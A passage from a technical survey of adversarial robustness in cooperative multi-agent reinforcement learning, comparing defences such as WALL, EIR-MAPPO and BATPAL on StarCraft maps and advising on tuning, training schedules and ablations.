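WALL also beats ROMANCE by 6 points under ROMANCE's own attack. Lee and colleagues tuned the number of rescuers and attacks for each map, but ran the other defences with their original authors' settings. This unequal tuning could explain the 6-point gap, but probably not the 34-point gap under the Wolfpack attack. As with IBAL, part of the larger gap probably comes from training WALL on the kind of attack used in the test.

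Lee and colleagues tested the parts of the attack by replacing them one at a time on 8m and MMM. Choosing the nearest teammates instead of the likely rescuers, or striking at random times, weakened the attack and produced less robust teams. Choosing the first victim to do the most harm, rather than at random, also produced less robust teams, even though it made the attack slightly stronger on MMM. Variety in the training attacks seems to matter more there than their strength. On 8m, training worked best when three of the eight agents were attacked at once and deteriorated with four.

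WALL also works with VDN, which adds up the agents' values, and with QPLEX, which can represent more kinds of team value than QMIX. WALL needs a team value to choose its attacks, so using it with MAPPO would require an extra network to estimate one.

### Working out which teammate to distrust

An agent needs to know that a teammate is under attack to respond correctly. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each agent a belief about which teammate, if any, an attacker controls. Its method, EIR-MAPPO, updates this belief from the agent's observations and feeds it into the policy.

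In the covering-fire example, B should stay back once the probability that A fails to cover exceeds about 0.10. Suppose B starts with a 5% belief that an attacker controls A and prevents it from covering. B then sees A make a move that a compromised agent makes 60% of the time and a loyal one 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the belief rises to 0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.24, so B should stay back. A policy without beliefs has to use a single compromise between trusting and distrusting A. Li and colleagues proved that as the belief converges on the truth, a policy that uses it does at least as well against the worst attacker as one without beliefs.

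EIR-MAPPO assumes that the attacker always tries to minimise the team's reward. A faulty robot may behave quite differently, and so may an attacker who wants to avoid detection. BATPAL, from Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, trains against attackers of different severity, defined as

(V_max − V₀)/(V_max − V_min).

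V₀ is the value of an ordinary trained team when the attacker controls one of its members. V_max is that team's value without an attack, and V_min is its value under the worst attacker. On 2s3z, Kazari and Dán used 15.3 for V_max and 4 for V_min, so an attacker that lowers the value to 10 has a severity of 0.47.

1. Train an ordinary team with MAPPO and measure V_max and V_min.
2. Divide the range of severity into bands, usually four, and create one attacker network for each.
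3. In each episode, choose a victim and a band at random, or no attack at all.
4. Train the attacker to harm the current team as much as possible while its severity against the ordinary team stays within its band.
5. Train the team at the same time, along with a network that estimates each agent's beliefs.

To keep the attacker in its band, step 4 minimises V − b[log(V₀ − l) + log(h − V₀)], where V is the current team's value, l and h are the values of V₀ at the edges of the band, and b is a small weight. As V₀ approaches either edge, one logarithm falls without limit, and the resulting penalty pushes the attacker back. Kazari and Dán also proved that attackers with different effects on the ordinary team must behave differently, but the guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a difference of 10 in value guarantees a KL divergence of only 0.005.

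The table gives win rates on two StarCraft maps when an attacker takes over one agent. "Ten" is the lowest win rate across ten attackers, and "unseen" is the lowest across the three that no method used in training. Gen-Maxmin trains against an attacker that behaves cooperatively half the time. The last row shows teams trained specifically for the attacker they face.

| Training | 2s3z, no attack | 2s3z, ten | 2s3z, unseen | MMM, ten | MMM, unseen |
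|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no defence | 96 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 42 |
| RAP | 94 | 8 | 20 | 74 | 78 |
| Gen-Maxmin | 98 | 0 | 12 | 49 | 70 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 96 | 7 | 27 | 61 | 62 |
| BATPAL | 98 | 38 | 52 | 78 | 82 |
| Attacker known | 100 | 64 | 75 | 84 | 87 |

BATPAL has a large lead on 2s3z, and it also leads against attackers from outside its training. But four of the ten attackers come from BATPAL's own training, which puts the other methods at a disadvantage in the "ten" columns. Seven of the ten come from the training of one defence or another, so most were not tailored to the team they attacked. BATPAL trailed on 11m, where its lowest win rate across seven attackers was 29%, compared with 39% for EIR-MAPPO and 40% for RAP.

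In the ablations on 2s3z, removing the belief cut BATPAL's win rate against an unseen attacker from 72% to 33%. Telling the agents the true band and victim, instead of letting them estimate both, gave only 34%. Kazari and Dán explain that the belief captures how severe an attack is, and an unseen attacker may not match any type from training. Replacing the bands with four fixed attackers gave a win rate of 42%.

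They also tested ROMANCE but noted that the comparison is unfair because ROMANCE is designed for attacks that alter a limited number of actions. On 2s3z, ROMANCE won 97% of its games without an attack and 5% to 23% when an attacker controlled one agent throughout.

BATPAL took between 2.4 and 4.2 times as long to train as plain MAPPO, and EIR-MAPPO took between 2.1 and 3.5 times as long. Training takes even longer with several victims at once, because it has to cover every combination of them. A BATPAL team trained for three victims on MMM won 32% of its games when the most harmful unseen attacker controlled two agents, and none when it controlled three.

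Neither method depends on how the attacker makes an agent misbehave, so in principle both also help when an attacker deceives one agent through its observations. When one agent is taken over, however, its teammates' own observations remain correct, whereas if an attacker slightly perturbs everyone's observations, the agents' beliefs rest on false information. The 2024 paper reports that EIR-MAPPO did better than its baselines under observation attacks, but Li and colleagues cited EIR-MAPPO in 2025 as an example of a method that remains vulnerable to such attacks.

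| Method | Learners | What the team trains against | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | QMIX, MADDPG, MAPPO, HAPPO | Small changes to observations and actions | A search at each update |
| Mutual information | Any with action probabilities | Nothing | Estimating average action probabilities |
| ROMANCE | QMIX | A limited number of altered actions | A population of attackers |
| WALL | QMIX, VDN, QPLEX | Altered actions of a victim and its rescuers | A planning network and 3 million steps |
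| EIR-MAPPO | MAPPO | One agent taken over | 2.1 to 3.5 times the training time |
| BATPAL | MAPPO | One agent taken over, at several levels of severity | 2.4 to 4.2 times the training time |

### An order of work

The experimenter should tune the undefended learner before adding a defence. On a new task, this means varying at least parameter sharing, advantage estimation, value normalisation and the critic's learning rate. The results table should include the tuned, undefended team to show how much robustness is achieved without a defence. As with single agents, the final test needs new attackers.

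The next step is to add one component that fits the expected threat. For small errors in every agent's observations, FGSM training or a smoothness penalty is a good start because it takes little compute. For a compromised teammate, training with random actions is the natural first attempt, and methods that use learned attackers or beliefs need to outperform it. Adding a second component straight away makes it impossible to tell which one helped, even though combined penalties often worked best for single agents. After each addition, λ and the learning rate need a new search because the old values were tuned for a different loss.

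The training budget can then rise gradually. If t₀ is the step at which the attack begins and t₁ the step at which it reaches full size, a linear schedule is

ε(t) = ε_final × min(1, max(0, (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀))).

With ε_final = 0.05, t₀ at 1 million steps and t₁ at 6 million, the budget is 0.025 after 3.5 million steps. The team first learns the task from clean observations, then adapts to gradually larger errors. Training should continue for a good while at the full budget, and only versions saved during that last stage should be candidates for the final test. An earlier version may have a better clean return simply because it trained on weaker attacks.

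Another schedule gradually raises λ, the weight of the state-adversarial penalty, while ε stays fixed. Ahmed kept ε at 0.15 and held λ at zero for the first 5% of training, then raised it over the next 15%. Once the penalty begins, it covers the full ε-ball but has little weight at first. Ahmed didn't test a rising ε, so the path-finding results don't show which schedule suits teams better. An experimenter who uses either schedule should compare it with a constant value, and should not change both ε and λ in the same comparison.

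The ablations need rerunning whenever the learner, the budget or the attack changes, because a component that helped at ε = 0.05 may be useless at 0.15. Adv-PPO has four added parts. Testing every combination with five seeds takes 80 training runs, whereas testing the full recipe and removing one part at a time takes 25. The smaller set of runs can miss cases where two parts do the same job, since removing either one alone makes no difference. Adding each part separately to the tuned learner would reveal this overlap and takes another 25 runs, including the learner by itself. Every version should train for the same total number of steps, including any pretraining or fine-tuning.
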